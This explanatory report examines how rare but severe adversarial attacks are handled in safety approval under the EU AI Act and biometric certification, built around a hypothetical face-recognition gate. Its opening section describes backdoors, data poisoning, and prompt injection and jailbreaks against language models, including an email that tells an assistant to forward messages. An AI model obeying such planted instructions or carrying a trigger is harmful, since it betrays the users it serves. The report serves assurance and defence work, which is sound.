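# Rare but severe adversarial attacks in the safety approval of machine-learning systems

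## Why a good average can hide a severe attack

Safety approval is the decision that a product is safe enough to be sold or put into service. In the European Union, this decision usually rests on a conformity assessment, a procedure that shows whether the product meets the legal requirements before it reaches the market. The maker may carry out the assessment alone for some products, but others require a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has designated for the work. The experienced judgement of the auditors also plays a crucial role in most such procedures, according to *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021), a proposal by the testing group TÜV Austria and the Johannes Kepler University Linz for certifying machine-learning software.

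The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets broad requirements for the systems it classes as high-risk and leaves the detail to technical standards. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain that a standard becomes a harmonised standard once the European Commission accepts it, and that a system that follows it is then presumed to conform to the law.

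Machine learning makes the assessor's job harder because nobody writes down the rules by which the system decides. Instead, a training program adjusts the numbers inside a model until its answers fit a large set of examples. The usual evidence that the model works is its performance on a test set, which contains examples that the developers kept out of training. The share of errors on the test set estimates the average failure rate, which is the share of inputs in ordinary use on which the model fails.

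Winter and colleagues state that this estimate assumes the test data and all future inputs are independent samples from the same unchanging real-world process. An attacker deliberately breaks that assumption by choosing the input, and can keep trying inputs until one makes the system fail.

### The main kinds of attack

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning system fail, through its inputs, training data or model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers all the kinds relevant here.

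The best-known kind of attack uses adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has changed, often slightly, so that the model gets them wrong. In one early case, researchers printed eyeglass frames that made a face recognition system either fail to recognize the wearer or mistake them for someone else. Other researchers fooled a road sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs.

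People outside laboratories also attack machine-learning systems, mostly with cruder methods. The identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face check in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or held up deepfakes, photographs and videos of others to claim unemployment benefits. Vassilev and colleagues also report on a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake log-in pages that steal passwords). Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, which the attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation.

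Poisoning happens earlier, during training, when an attacker slips material into the training data. For instance, they might send spam full of words from legitimate mail, so that a filter trained on it starts to block good messages. In a separate presentation on chatbots and similar systems, Vassilev says that poisoning about 0.001% of the data, or one part in 100,000, can cause failures.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the first published case, BadNets (2017), researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels on those images. The finished classifier then put any image with the patch into the class they had picked. A later team did the same to face recognition, using sunglasses and earrings as triggers. Backdoors are designed to keep the model's average performance good. Vassilev and colleagues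 note that the trigger must be rare in normal operation, since otherwise it would spoil the system's ordinary performance and make users suspicious.

Two further kinds of attack target language models, the programs behind chatbots. In prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the model will process. For example, an e-mail might contain instructions for the assistant that reads it to forward other messages to the attacker. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model drops its restrictions, for example by asking it to play a character who has none.

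### Two meanings of "rare"

People who call such attacks rare may mean that the harmful inputs are a tiny share of all possible inputs, or that few attackers ever try. These are separate facts with different consequences, and if an approval file describes an attack only as "rare", readers can't tell which one the maker has shown.

Since *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example", researchers have puzzled over how a network can do so well on new images yet fail on altered copies that look the same to a person. The paper tentatively proposed that adversarial inputs have extremely low probability, so a test set hardly ever contains one, yet they lie close to virtually every test case, as fractions lie close to every number.

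*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes a classifier that should sort numbers into positive and negative but follows a faulty rule. It answers "positive" for positive irrational numbers and negative rational ones, and "negative" for the rest. A real number drawn at random is irrational with probability one, so the classifier's measured failure rate on random tests is zero. Yet arbitrarily close to any number it gets right, there is a rational number it gets wrong.

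This is a toy example, and whether real networks fail for this reason is an open question. The 2016 paper asks what mechanism would create such pockets of error, and the 2013 paper acknowledges that it was not known how often adversarial inputs occur. The example does establish the narrower point an assessor needs, that a system can make no errors on a random test even if every input has an adversarial neighbour.

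Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, put numbers on the blindness of random tests. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting even one failure. They also write the difference between ordinary use and attack as a formula. Let *f* be the model, *x* an input with correct answer *y*, and *L* the loss, a number that grows with the error. Ordinary testing estimates the average loss

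$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(x),y)\big],$$

whereas an attacker who may move each input by less than a distance ε causes an average loss of up to

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\Big].$$

Here *D* measures how far the altered input *x′* is from the original. The only change is the maximum inside the brackets. A few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate an average, but they can't be relied on to find the maximum, because the worst *x′* may be an input that random sampling would never produce.

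An attacker can search for failures directly instead of sampling inputs at random. Someone who can submit inputs and see the system's scores can change an image slightly, keep the changes that move the score towards the result they want, and repeat. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques of this sort, which need no knowledge of the model's inner workings, typically succeed in fewer than 1,000 queries. If querying the target is risky, attackers can train a substitute model, develop the attack on it and then use that attack on the target, though this does not always work. Directed search also helps testers. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) describes adversarial searches that found failures with 198 and 3,100 times fewer samples than random sampling. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour,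 there are prompts that will trigger it.

A small share of harmful inputs makes accidental failures unlikely but gives little protection against someone who searches for those inputs. The searcher is limited by the queries, time and equipment needed and by the risk of getting caught, and an assessor can infer very little about these limits from the share of harmful inputs.

The case for leniency is better when an attack is rarely attempted. *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models* (2020) treats risk as both likelihood and severity, and concludes that a very damaging alteration that almost never occurs requires less action than a milder one that occurs regularly. Carlini and colleagues similarly concede, about the common example of altered road signs, that real adversaries may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars.

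The argument applies only partly to deliberate attacks. The 2020 paper makes it about image corruptions. How often fog or a dirty lens spoils a picture does not depend on what anyone hopes to gain, but attacks can suddenly become more frequent when somebody publishes a working method or when there is more to gain. The tens of thousands of attempts on ID.me, for example, came when passing the face check could give access to relief money. A maker who relies on a low number of attempts should be able to say where the number comes from and what would change it.

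### A gate at 200 chemical plants

Suppose a manufacturer seeks approval for a face-recognition gate that admits staff at 200 chemical plants, all of which use the same model. In 30,000 trials with strangers who did not try to deceive it, the gate admitted none. But a stranger wearing a certain printed pattern gets in on 20% of attempts.

Biometrics researchers call the stranger in those 30,000 trials a zero-effort impostor. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026), a study of attacks that try several face images in turn, uses this impostor as its baseline. It gives a rough upper limit on the impostor's chance of being accepted, which is the number of tries multiplied by the false match rate (the share of strangers that the system wrongly accepts). Suppose the gate's false match rate were one in 10,000, about the highest that 30,000 clean trials leave plausible.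 In ten tries, an ordinary stranger would have at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being accepted, while someone using the printed pattern would have about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, if each try is independent of the others. Since the plants share a model, a pattern that works at one of them will probably work at the rest, though differences in cameras and lighting may affect the result.

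Published evidence suggests that the invented figure of 20% is unremarkable. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026), which deals with faces printed on clothing, reviews earlier tests in which attackers held up a printed photograph or replayed a video. With a few exceptions, the systems accepted over 90% of these attempts, and those that were better at recognising genuine users seemed more prone to the attack. Three-dimensional masks succeeded in up to 28.2% of cases when the system was set to accept 0.1% of ordinary impostors, but the systems stopped them at a stricter setting of 0.01%. The gate's manufacturer could fairly cite that last result, since 30,000 clean trials suggest a strict setting. But a mask copies a face, while a printed pattern can exploit a quirk of the model, so stopping masks is little evidence that the gate would stop patterns.

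Tests on other biometrics give similar results, but the success rate depends on how the testers count. *CAAP* (2026) reports on printed patches that fool palmprint recognition, tested on ten people with 400 photographs. Impersonating a particular person was harder than causing an error, but it sometimes worked. The study counts an impersonation as a success if at least one of 20 images works. By that count, the gate's pattern, which works on 20% of attempts, would score almost 99%. An attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed, therefore means little unless the report specifies the attacker and the number of tries.

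Such attacks may also be hard to carry out. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) distinguishes dodging, where the attacker only wants to go unrecognised, from impersonation, and only impersonation would get an attacker through a gate that opens only for known staff. It also notes that physical attacks often require fabrication, special equipment or tailoring to one identity. But they may be getting easier. *Ghost Attack* (2026) describes a low-cost optical illusion, built from consumer electronics, that got past five face-recognition models and anti-spoofing software, though its success varied by model. The five models were open-source, so the result does not necessarily apply to a commercial gate.

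### How pooling makes the attack disappear

Now suppose the test laboratory knows about the printed pattern and includes it in its tests. It runs 9,900 ordinary trials, with no failures, and 100 attack trials, with 20 failures. The laboratory allows an overall failure rate of 1%. Twenty failures in 10,000 tests is 0.2%, so the gate passes easily.

Every figure in that report is correct, but the overall rate depends on the mix of trials, which the laboratory chose. When ordinary trials produce no failures, the overall rate is the attack success rate multiplied by the share of attack trials, here 20% × 1%. The table varies the mix and keeps the gate and the pattern the same.

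| Attack trials among 10,000 tests | Failures | Overall failure rate | Result under a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.02% | pass |
| 100 | 20 | 0.2% | pass |
| 500 | 100 | 1% | exactly at the limit |
| 1,000 | 200 | 2% | fail |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | fail |

With 100 attack trials, even a pattern that opened the gate every time would bring the overall rate only to 1%. Weakness to the pattern, however bad, therefore cannot make the gate fail a limit of this kind.

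A pooled rate would predict how often the gate goes wrong in use if one in every hundred people at the gates really did wear the pattern, but nobody has measured that share, and attackers can change it. The pooled rate also gives every failure the same weight, whether or not the person let in means to sabotage the plant. It therefore hides the tail risk, which is the part of the total risk that comes from unlikely but very harmful outcomes.

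The clean record in ordinary trials is also not indirect evidence of strength under attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe a trade-off between average-case and worst-case performance, in which systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to do worse against adversaries. The laboratory should report 0 failures in 9,900 ordinary trials and 20 failures in 100 attack trials as separate results.

Even with separate figures, the assessor still has to establish what the rules require, and whether a 20% success rate for one known pattern counts against approval at all. The tests are also limited, because the laboratory tried only the one pattern it knew about and an attacker may find a better one. The assessor then has to decide how to weigh a severe attack that few people may ever attempt against 30,000 trials without a mistake.

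## What the EU AI Act and its draft standards require

The AI Act requires the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, to assess and reduce the system's risks. For some systems, an outside body must check the result. The Act sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed, so an assessor can't look up whether a 20% success rate is too high for the gate. The EU changed some details of the Act in July 2026, when it adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

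### Whether the gate counts as high-risk

Only high-risk systems need a conformity assessment under the Act. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that other EU safety laws already cover, such as a lift or a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes biometrics, recruitment and law enforcement.

The critical infrastructure entry on that list covers digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical production, so the danger at a chemical plant does not put the gate on the list. The gate could only come in under biometrics, where Annex III includes remote biometric identification systems, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines. Article 3, reproduced as amended in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus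 on AI* (2026), defines these as systems that identify people "without their active involvement", typically at a distance, by comparing them with a reference database.

The classification therefore depends largely on the design. If employees present a badge and the gate compares each face with the photograph stored for that badge, the system performs biometric verification, which Annex III excludes. If the camera searches the whole staff list as people walk towards the gate, the system comes much closer to remote identification.

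The manufacturer could still object that Recital 15, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, mentions security access to premises among the purposes of verification. Recitals are not strictly binding, but Nolte and colleagues point out that the EU's Court of Justice has given them great weight. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) have a section on remote identification, and the final version may settle such cases.

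If the gate searches the staff list as people approach and the manufacturer accepts the high-risk label, that label comes from how the gate identifies people and has nothing to do with sabotage. A badge-and-face gate with the same weakness, at the same 200 plants, might need no assessment under the Act.

### Probability, severity and the risk that remains

Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but does not specify how to combine them. For the gate, the probability depends on how many people try the pattern, how often it works and how often an intruder then causes harm. Suppose one person a year tries it somewhere among the 200 plants. If each person gets one try, a 20% success rate means one intruder every five years on average. If each person can make ten tries before anybody reacts, the average is almost one intruder a year. The manufacturer's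 assumptions about how many people try, and how many tries each gets, can therefore matter as much as the laboratory's measurement.

Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the product's life. The residual risk, meaning the risk left after protective measures, must be acceptable but need not be zero. Article 9(5) applies this test to the residual risk from each hazard as well as to the overall residual risk. This is a strong legal argument against relying on the pooled failure rate of 0.2%, because entry with a printed pattern is a separate hazard, and a gate with an acceptable overall risk can still fail the test for that hazard.

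Article 9(8) also requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined beforehand. The laboratory's 1% limit on all failures is such a threshold, but it is useless for judging this hazard. The assessor can reasonably ask for a separate threshold for attack success, fixed before the tests began.

CEN and CENELEC, the European organisations writing the standards for the Act, released a draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (2026), for comment in May 2026. According to its scope, the draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels, so providers choose the levels themselves. Like Article 9(5), the draft separates the criteria for individual residual risks from those for the overall residual risk.

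A note to the draft's definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" states that misuse can be intentional, so a provider can't ignore deception merely because it is deliberate. However, the notes refer to users, and an intruder is not a user in the ordinary sense. The provider must also take into account the state of the art, which the draft defines as generally accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest experimental research. The gate's manufacturer may therefore not have to adopt a defence that exists only in a research paper, even though an attacker can use an attack published in one.

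### What Article 15 requires against faults and against attackers

Article 15 contains the product requirements most relevant to safety approval. Its first paragraph, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout their lifecycle. Nolte and colleagues match the Act's "robustness" to a system's ability to cope with accidental disturbances. Researchers usually call resistance to deliberate manipulation "adversarial robustness", but the Act treats it as cybersecurity, so the requirements on attacks are in the cybersecurity paragraph rather than the robustness one.

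Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the system's levels of accuracy and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use, but it sets no matching duty for resistance to attack. The manufacturer must therefore disclose how accurately the gate performs in ordinary use, but Article 15(3) does not require it to disclose the 20% as well.

Article 13 partly closes this gap by requiring the instructions to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, along with known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. But it mentions metrics only for accuracy, so a manufacturer might try to give only a general description of robustness and cybersecurity. Since the laboratory has already seen the pattern work, the assessor can at least insist that the instructions mention it. The plants need that information to guard against the weakness.

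Nolte and colleagues read the Act's annex on technical documentation as requiring accuracy figures overall and for the specific groups of people the system is intended to be used on. This protects, for example, a group of employees whom the gate often fails to recognise. Intruders are not such a group, so this requirement does not make the provider report the attack figure separately.

Article 15 treats faults and attacks separately. Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" regarding errors, faults and inconsistencies. Article 15(5) requires them to be "resilient" against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their use, outputs or performance. The European Commission's non-binding summary above the legal text uses "resilient" for both.

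Nolte and colleagues conclude from the wording that the duty to protect against attackers is weaker than the duty to protect against faults. They suggest that a slightly lower standard is justified because faults are mostly within the provider's control, while attacks by outsiders are less so. Other parts of the text support their reading. Measures against attackers need only be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Article 15(5), which covers attacks, mentions only technical measures, while Article 15(4), which covers faults, explicitly requires organisational measures as well.

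But the wording can also be read the other way. "As possible" limits a duty as well as extending it, because it requires only what can be done, and "resilient" in Article 15(5) has no such limit. Article 15(5) is also more detailed. It lists measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, and names poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples.

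The argument from control does not fit the gate very well either. The manufacturer has no more control over fog or a dirty lens than over an intruder's plans. But it does control the training data and the choice of model, which affect how the gate reacts to both fog and printed patterns.

Article 15(4) and Article 15(5) can also apply to the same weakness in a model. If a visitor happens to wear a shirt with a print that opens the gate, that is an error under Article 15(4), and the gate must be as resilient to it as possible. If someone wears the same shirt to open the gate, Article 15(5) applies. A manufacturer that takes Article 15(4) seriously would therefore have to work on the weakness even without Article 15(5).

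Nolte, Rateike and Finck are probably right that the Act demands somewhat more effort against faults than against attacks. A provider must keep reducing faults while it can, but may stop strengthening a system against attackers once its level of protection is appropriate. This difference does not make a 20% attack success rate appropriate, because the residual risk must still be acceptable under Article 9, whether it comes from faults or attacks.

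### Which weaknesses count, and in which part of the gate

Article 15(5) has special rules for "AI-specific vulnerabilities" but does not define the term. Nolte and colleagues propose imagining that the AI model is replaced with one that follows rules written by people, and asking whether the vulnerability would disappear. If a card reader with fixed rules controlled the gate, the printed pattern would not work, so the vulnerability to that pattern is AI-specific. An intruder could still force a weak bolt, which is therefore not an AI-specific vulnerability. Nolte and colleagues also find "model flaws", another term in Article 15(5), too vague to apply without guidance because it has no established meaning in machine learning.

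The Act regulates whole systems, whereas researchers mostly test models. Nolte and colleagues argue that the assessor should examine each component and then work out how the whole system performs. The gate has a camera, a face-matching model and a barrier, and may have software that checks for a live person. A pattern that fools the matching model may fail at the liveness check. But two components that resist attack separately may fail together if the same pattern fools both. The 20% is useful to the assessor only if the laboratory measured it on the complete gate.

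Under Article 42(2), a provider can also rely on a cybersecurity certificate. A system certified through a scheme under the Cybersecurity Act (an earlier EU law) is presumed to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as the certificate covers them. A certificate that covers only the gate's network connections and software updates would therefore not show that the gate resists printed patterns. The assessor should check what the certifier tested before accepting the presumption.

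### The draft standard on attacks

The draft standard for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, which also dates from May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out a sequence in which the provider describes the circumstances of use, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, determines the risks, chooses measures, tests them and documents the work. It has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling adversarial attacks.

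The contents list also includes a clause on adversarial testing, with sections on identifying relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and assumptions about what the attacker knows. Other clauses cover poisoning tests, red-team testing (in which testers play the attacker) and acceptance criteria. These headings correspond to facts that the first laboratory report on the gate left out, such as what the pattern's designer knew about the model. They do not show whether the acceptance criteria are numbers or who sets them. The clause on acceptance criteria shares a single page with several other clauses, which leaves little space for separate thresholds for different kinds of product.

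Two principles in the introduction limit the assurance the standard provides. The first is that the document does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. The second is that a provider may use alternative measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as it justifies them in the technical documentation. For instance, if the manufacturer found no workable way to make the model resist printed patterns, it might propose guards at the gates and explain why they are enough. That could be a good solution, and the draft covers organisational measures as well as technical ones, although Article 15(5) mentions only technical ones. But the assessor would then need evidence about the guards, such as how often they notice somebody wearing the pattern.

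The draft's definitions also affect what a laboratory looks for. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" compared with an expected one. A bold pattern printed across someone's clothing is arguably not small, and a test plan built only around tiny changes to images would miss the pattern that opens the gate. The draft's term "model evasion" is broader and covers any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on specific inputs.

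Critics were objecting to the lack of numbers before these drafts appeared. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) object in *Lost in Vagueness* that the robustness provisions of Article 15 give no parameters, metrics or thresholds for acceptance, and that general standards alone would leave providers too much room for arbitrary choices. They argue that robustness has no meaning until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and under which disturbances. At the gate, the stable quantity might be the share of strangers wrongly admitted or the share of staff wrongly refused. A manufacturer could set a stricter threshold for admission, which would improve the first but worsen the second.

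The choice of metric can also make a product look more robust than it is. Nolte and colleagues explain that researchers often measure robustness as the difference between performance on ordinary data and on altered data, and that a model may look more robust under one metric than under another. They call for research into possible "robustness hacking", in which developers would choose the robustness metric that suits them, as some do with fairness metrics. The laboratory's pooled failure rate similarly makes the gate look better than it is.

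Tamponi and colleagues propose layered standards. General standards would set shared principles and terms, and domain-specific standards would identify the relevant risks and guide the choice of methods. A regularly updated collection of benchmarks and good practice would support both. They also doubt that the planned ISO/IEC 24029-3, on testing neural networks, could supply enough detail for every context.

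The May 2026 drafts only partly address them. prEN 18282 requires the provider to analyse the circumstances of use, but it is a general standard for all high-risk systems. A single numerical limit for all of these would make little sense, since a 20% attack success rate has different consequences at a chemical plant than in a recruitment tool. A standard for access gates at hazardous sites could sensibly set a numerical limit. Until such a standard exists, the assessor has to judge the manufacturer's reasons as well as its results.

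### Who checks the gate

Article 43 determines who carries out the conformity assessment. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026), by Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues at the German Accreditation Body, sets out the routes. Providers of biometric systems may choose between self-assessment under Annex VI and a notified body under Annex VII if they fully apply harmonised standards or common specifications, which are substitute rules from the Commission. Otherwise they must use a notified body. Providers of most other Annex III systems assess themselves under Annex VI.

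| | Self-assessment (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The provider | An independent body |
| Quality management system | The provider checks it once | The body assesses it and keeps it under surveillance |
| The product | The provider checks its own technical documentation | The body checks the documentation and may run tests |
| After approval | No outside surveillance | Surveillance, including further tests of the system |

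As of early December 2026, the gate would have to go to a notified body. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission has cited EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard for the Act, in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows it is presumed to conform with Article 17, which covers quality management. The presumption does not extend to Article 9 or Article 15, so it can't help the manufacturer show that the gate resists attack.

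The other standards are late. The standards organisations missed the Commission's first deadline of April 2025 and its second of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The drafts on risk management and cybersecurity may still change after the consultation.

Work on robustness is also unfinished. The prEN 18229 series covers trustworthiness, and its first part deals with logging, transparency and human oversight. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, shows that work on a fifth part, on robustness, began only on 4 August 2026. The development of the standards has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026), European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the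 Commission to make the process more transparent.

If the Commission cites the missing standards before the gate reaches the market, the manufacturer could apply them in full and assess its own product, with no outside check on a known and severe weakness. The permission to use justified alternatives could weaken scrutiny further, because it is unclear whether a manufacturer that relies on one has still "fully applied" the standard. If it has, Annex VI would not require anyone outside the company to examine the justification before the gate goes on sale.

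Jacobs and colleagues criticise self-assessment mainly because it happens only once. A single inspection gives little information about a system that keeps learning or is too opaque to predict, so they consider it essential to examine how the company handles changes and unexpected events, and to keep checking. Repeated checks matter especially for attacks, because attackers keep learning even when the system is fixed.

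They also object to the rules for AI inside products that other laws cover. For these products, the Act mostly uses those laws' assessment procedures, some of which do not examine the company's quality management. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have added that examination but removed the Act's own requirements for checking the technical documentation and testing the system. In some cases, an assessor could then have approved the organisation without testing the AI. Their article was accepted in March 2026, before the final regulation, so it discusses the proposal.

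Assessment by a notified body does not guarantee that severe attacks will be found either. Jacobs and colleagues note that other scholars have criticised relying on private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess. How useful the Annex VII route is for safety approval depends on whether the notified body looks for attacks itself or only reads the manufacturer's report.

### When the duties begin

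According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after its publication. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, including the gate, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws cover. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that these dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards remain unfinished.

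According to Legal 500, a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. The regulation's recitals call for assessing this by type and model. If the manufacturer starts selling the gate in autumn 2027, the gate may therefore stay outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly.

Retraining the face-matching model to resist the printed pattern might count as a significant design change and bring the gate under the Act. This could give a manufacturer that wanted to avoid the assessment a reason to leave the weakness alone. Liability may discourage that choice. Jacobs and colleagues warn that even the CE marking, by which a provider indicates that its product conforms, does not protect against product liability. A manufacturer that knew about the pattern and did nothing would have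 a weak defence.

### Duties after approval

After approval, the provider must run a post-market monitoring system, collecting and reviewing experience from use so that it can correct problems quickly. This can work well for ordinary errors, because employees whom the gate wrongly refuses will complain. But a successful intruder won't report the error, and the gate will record a normal admission under an employee's name. The provider would have to search for such cases, for example by comparing admissions with shift rosters or checking whether an employee apparently entered two plants within minutes.

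Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities. Article 3 limits these to incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A stranger who opens the gate with the pattern, looks around and leaves has probably not caused a serious incident. CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282 defines a cybersecurity incident much more broadly, to include events that only have the potential to compromise the system, but this definition does not extend the legal duty to report. The authorities may therefore never hear of the harmless intrusions that would show how often people try the attack, which is the number the manufacturer most needs to estimate its probability.

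Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3 defines such a modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A manufacturer that expects to retrain the model against new patterns can therefore describe the retraining in its original file to avoid a new assessment. The assessor should then ask how the manufacturer will repeat the attack tests after each retraining, since a model that has learned to reject one pattern may have become weaker against another.

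A new attack, by contrast, is not a modification of the gate, so Article 43(4) does not require a new assessment, even if somebody publishes a pattern that opens the gate on 90% of attempts. The manufacturer must still update its risk management and keep the gate's cybersecurity at an appropriate level. If a notified body assessed the gate under Annex VII, it can consider the new pattern during surveillance. If the manufacturer assessed the gate itself, the manufacturer must notice the pattern and decide what to do, unless an authority steps in.

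## How approval of biometric systems, medical devices, vehicles and aircraft treats attacks

The AI Act lets the manufacturer decide how often an attack may succeed. Other approval systems have also had to deal with attackers, and the table compares four of them: an industry certification scheme for biometric products, the US rules for medical devices, the UN rules for vehicles and the EU rules for aircraft. Only the biometrics scheme sets a numerical limit on how often an attack may succeed.

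| | Evidence before approval | How assessors score attacks | Can a good average offset one bad attack? | If an attack appears after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Laboratory tests with 14 types of attack | Measured success rate for each type | No | Later versions of the test can include it |
| Medical devices | Threat model, security risk assessment, security tests | Ease of exploitation and possible harm | No fixed rule, but one serious weakness can block clearance | Makers of connected devices must provide updates |
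| Vehicles | Certified security management, risk assessment and tests for each vehicle type | Usually ease of attack and impact | Not by averaging, but a maker can accept a risk if it gives reasons | The maker must respond and report to the authority |
| Aircraft | Safety analysis with numerical targets, separate security assessment | Failures by probability, electronic attacks separately | No, each catastrophic failure has its own target | The authority can order corrections |

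### Biometrics: a limit for each type of attack

Biometrics testers call an attempt to fool the sensor a presentation attack. A stranger wearing the printed pattern at the gate is one example. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing against these attacks, specifies what laboratories should measure and report but sets no pass mark. For a complete system, they measure the share of impostor attacks of one type that the system accepts. Attacks are of the same type if the testers make the objects by the same method, so paper masks of different people count as one type.

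The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets the pass marks for two of the alliance's certification programmes. The alliance is an industry association that promotes log-in without passwords. One programme covers the biometric part of log-in devices, and the other covers software that compares a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. Neither covers gates, so the pass marks apply to the chemical plants only by analogy.

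An accredited laboratory chooses 14 types of attack. For each type, it makes one object for each of 15 enrolled people and presents every object ten times. That gives 150 trials per type and 2,100 in total.

| Programme and level | Limit for each type | Most acceptances allowed in 150 trials | Limit across all types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-in devices, levels 1 and 1+ | 15% | 22 | none |
| Log-in devices, levels 2 and 2+ | 7% | 10 | none |
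| Selfie against identity document, both levels | 7% | 10 | 4% |

At a success rate of 20%, the gate's pattern would get a stranger in about 30 times in 150 trials, which is too many to pass at any level. If the trials are independent, the gate would still have about a 6% chance of passing by luck at the most lenient level, which allows no more than 22 successes.

When the FIDO Alliance tests ordinary strangers and genuine users, it guards against products passing by luck by requiring the upper end of an 80% confidence interval, not just the measured rate, to be below the limit. For attacks, it compares only the measured rate with the limit. It still expects developers to aim well below the limit, since a product that only just meets it could fail the next test.

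The 4% limit applies to the pooled rate across all 14 attack types, in addition to the separate limit for each type. Suppose the gate accepts 30 of 150 attacks that use the printed pattern, which is one of the 14 types, and stops all the others. The pooled rate is then 30 in 2,100, or 1.4%, so the gate fails only because of the separate limit. A product that accepts 10 of 150 attacks of every type passes all 14 separate tests but fails the pooled limit, because its pooled rate is 6.7%.

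The scheme's limits used to be looser. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2018) required a success rate below 20% for five of the six easier types of attack and three of the four harder ones, and below 50% for all ten. A product could therefore pass even if one easy attack and one hard attack each worked almost half the time. The gate could have passed if its pattern had been one of these two exceptions. The alliance changed the limit to 7% in 2020 and added the 15% level in 2021.

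Even when each type of attack has its own limit, companies may publish only the combined rate for all types. Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime* reports that a fingerprint product accepted under 1% of 2,100 attacks, or at most 20, against a limit of 7%. If all 20 came from one type of attack, the rate for that type would be 13%, almost twice the limit. Only the certificate, which requires every type to meet the limit, rules this out.

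The laboratory gives its full report only to the vendor and the FIDO Alliance, and only the vendor may pass it on. The certificate records the level and its threshold, so a plant operator who wants to know which attack worked best would have to ask the vendor.

The scheme counts transactions, and a transaction can include several attempts before the product finally accepts or rejects the person. The 20% success rate at the gate is per attempt. If the gate allows three attempts before it refuses someone, and the attempts are independent, the pattern succeeds in 49% of transactions.

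### What the biometric test leaves out

The scheme can accept 29,890 error-free comparisons among 245 people as evidence of a false accept rate of one in 10,000, and the gate's 30,000 clean trials provide about as much evidence. But the FIDO Alliance cautions that this rate does not show how a product behaves under a dedicated attack.

The attack tests are also narrow. The alliance sorts attacks into three levels by the time, expertise and equipment they need and by how hard it is to obtain the victim's biometric data. Laboratories test only the lower two levels. For faces, these include printed photographs, photographs and videos on screens, simple deepfakes and paper masks. Silicone masks and 3D-printed faces belong to the highest level.

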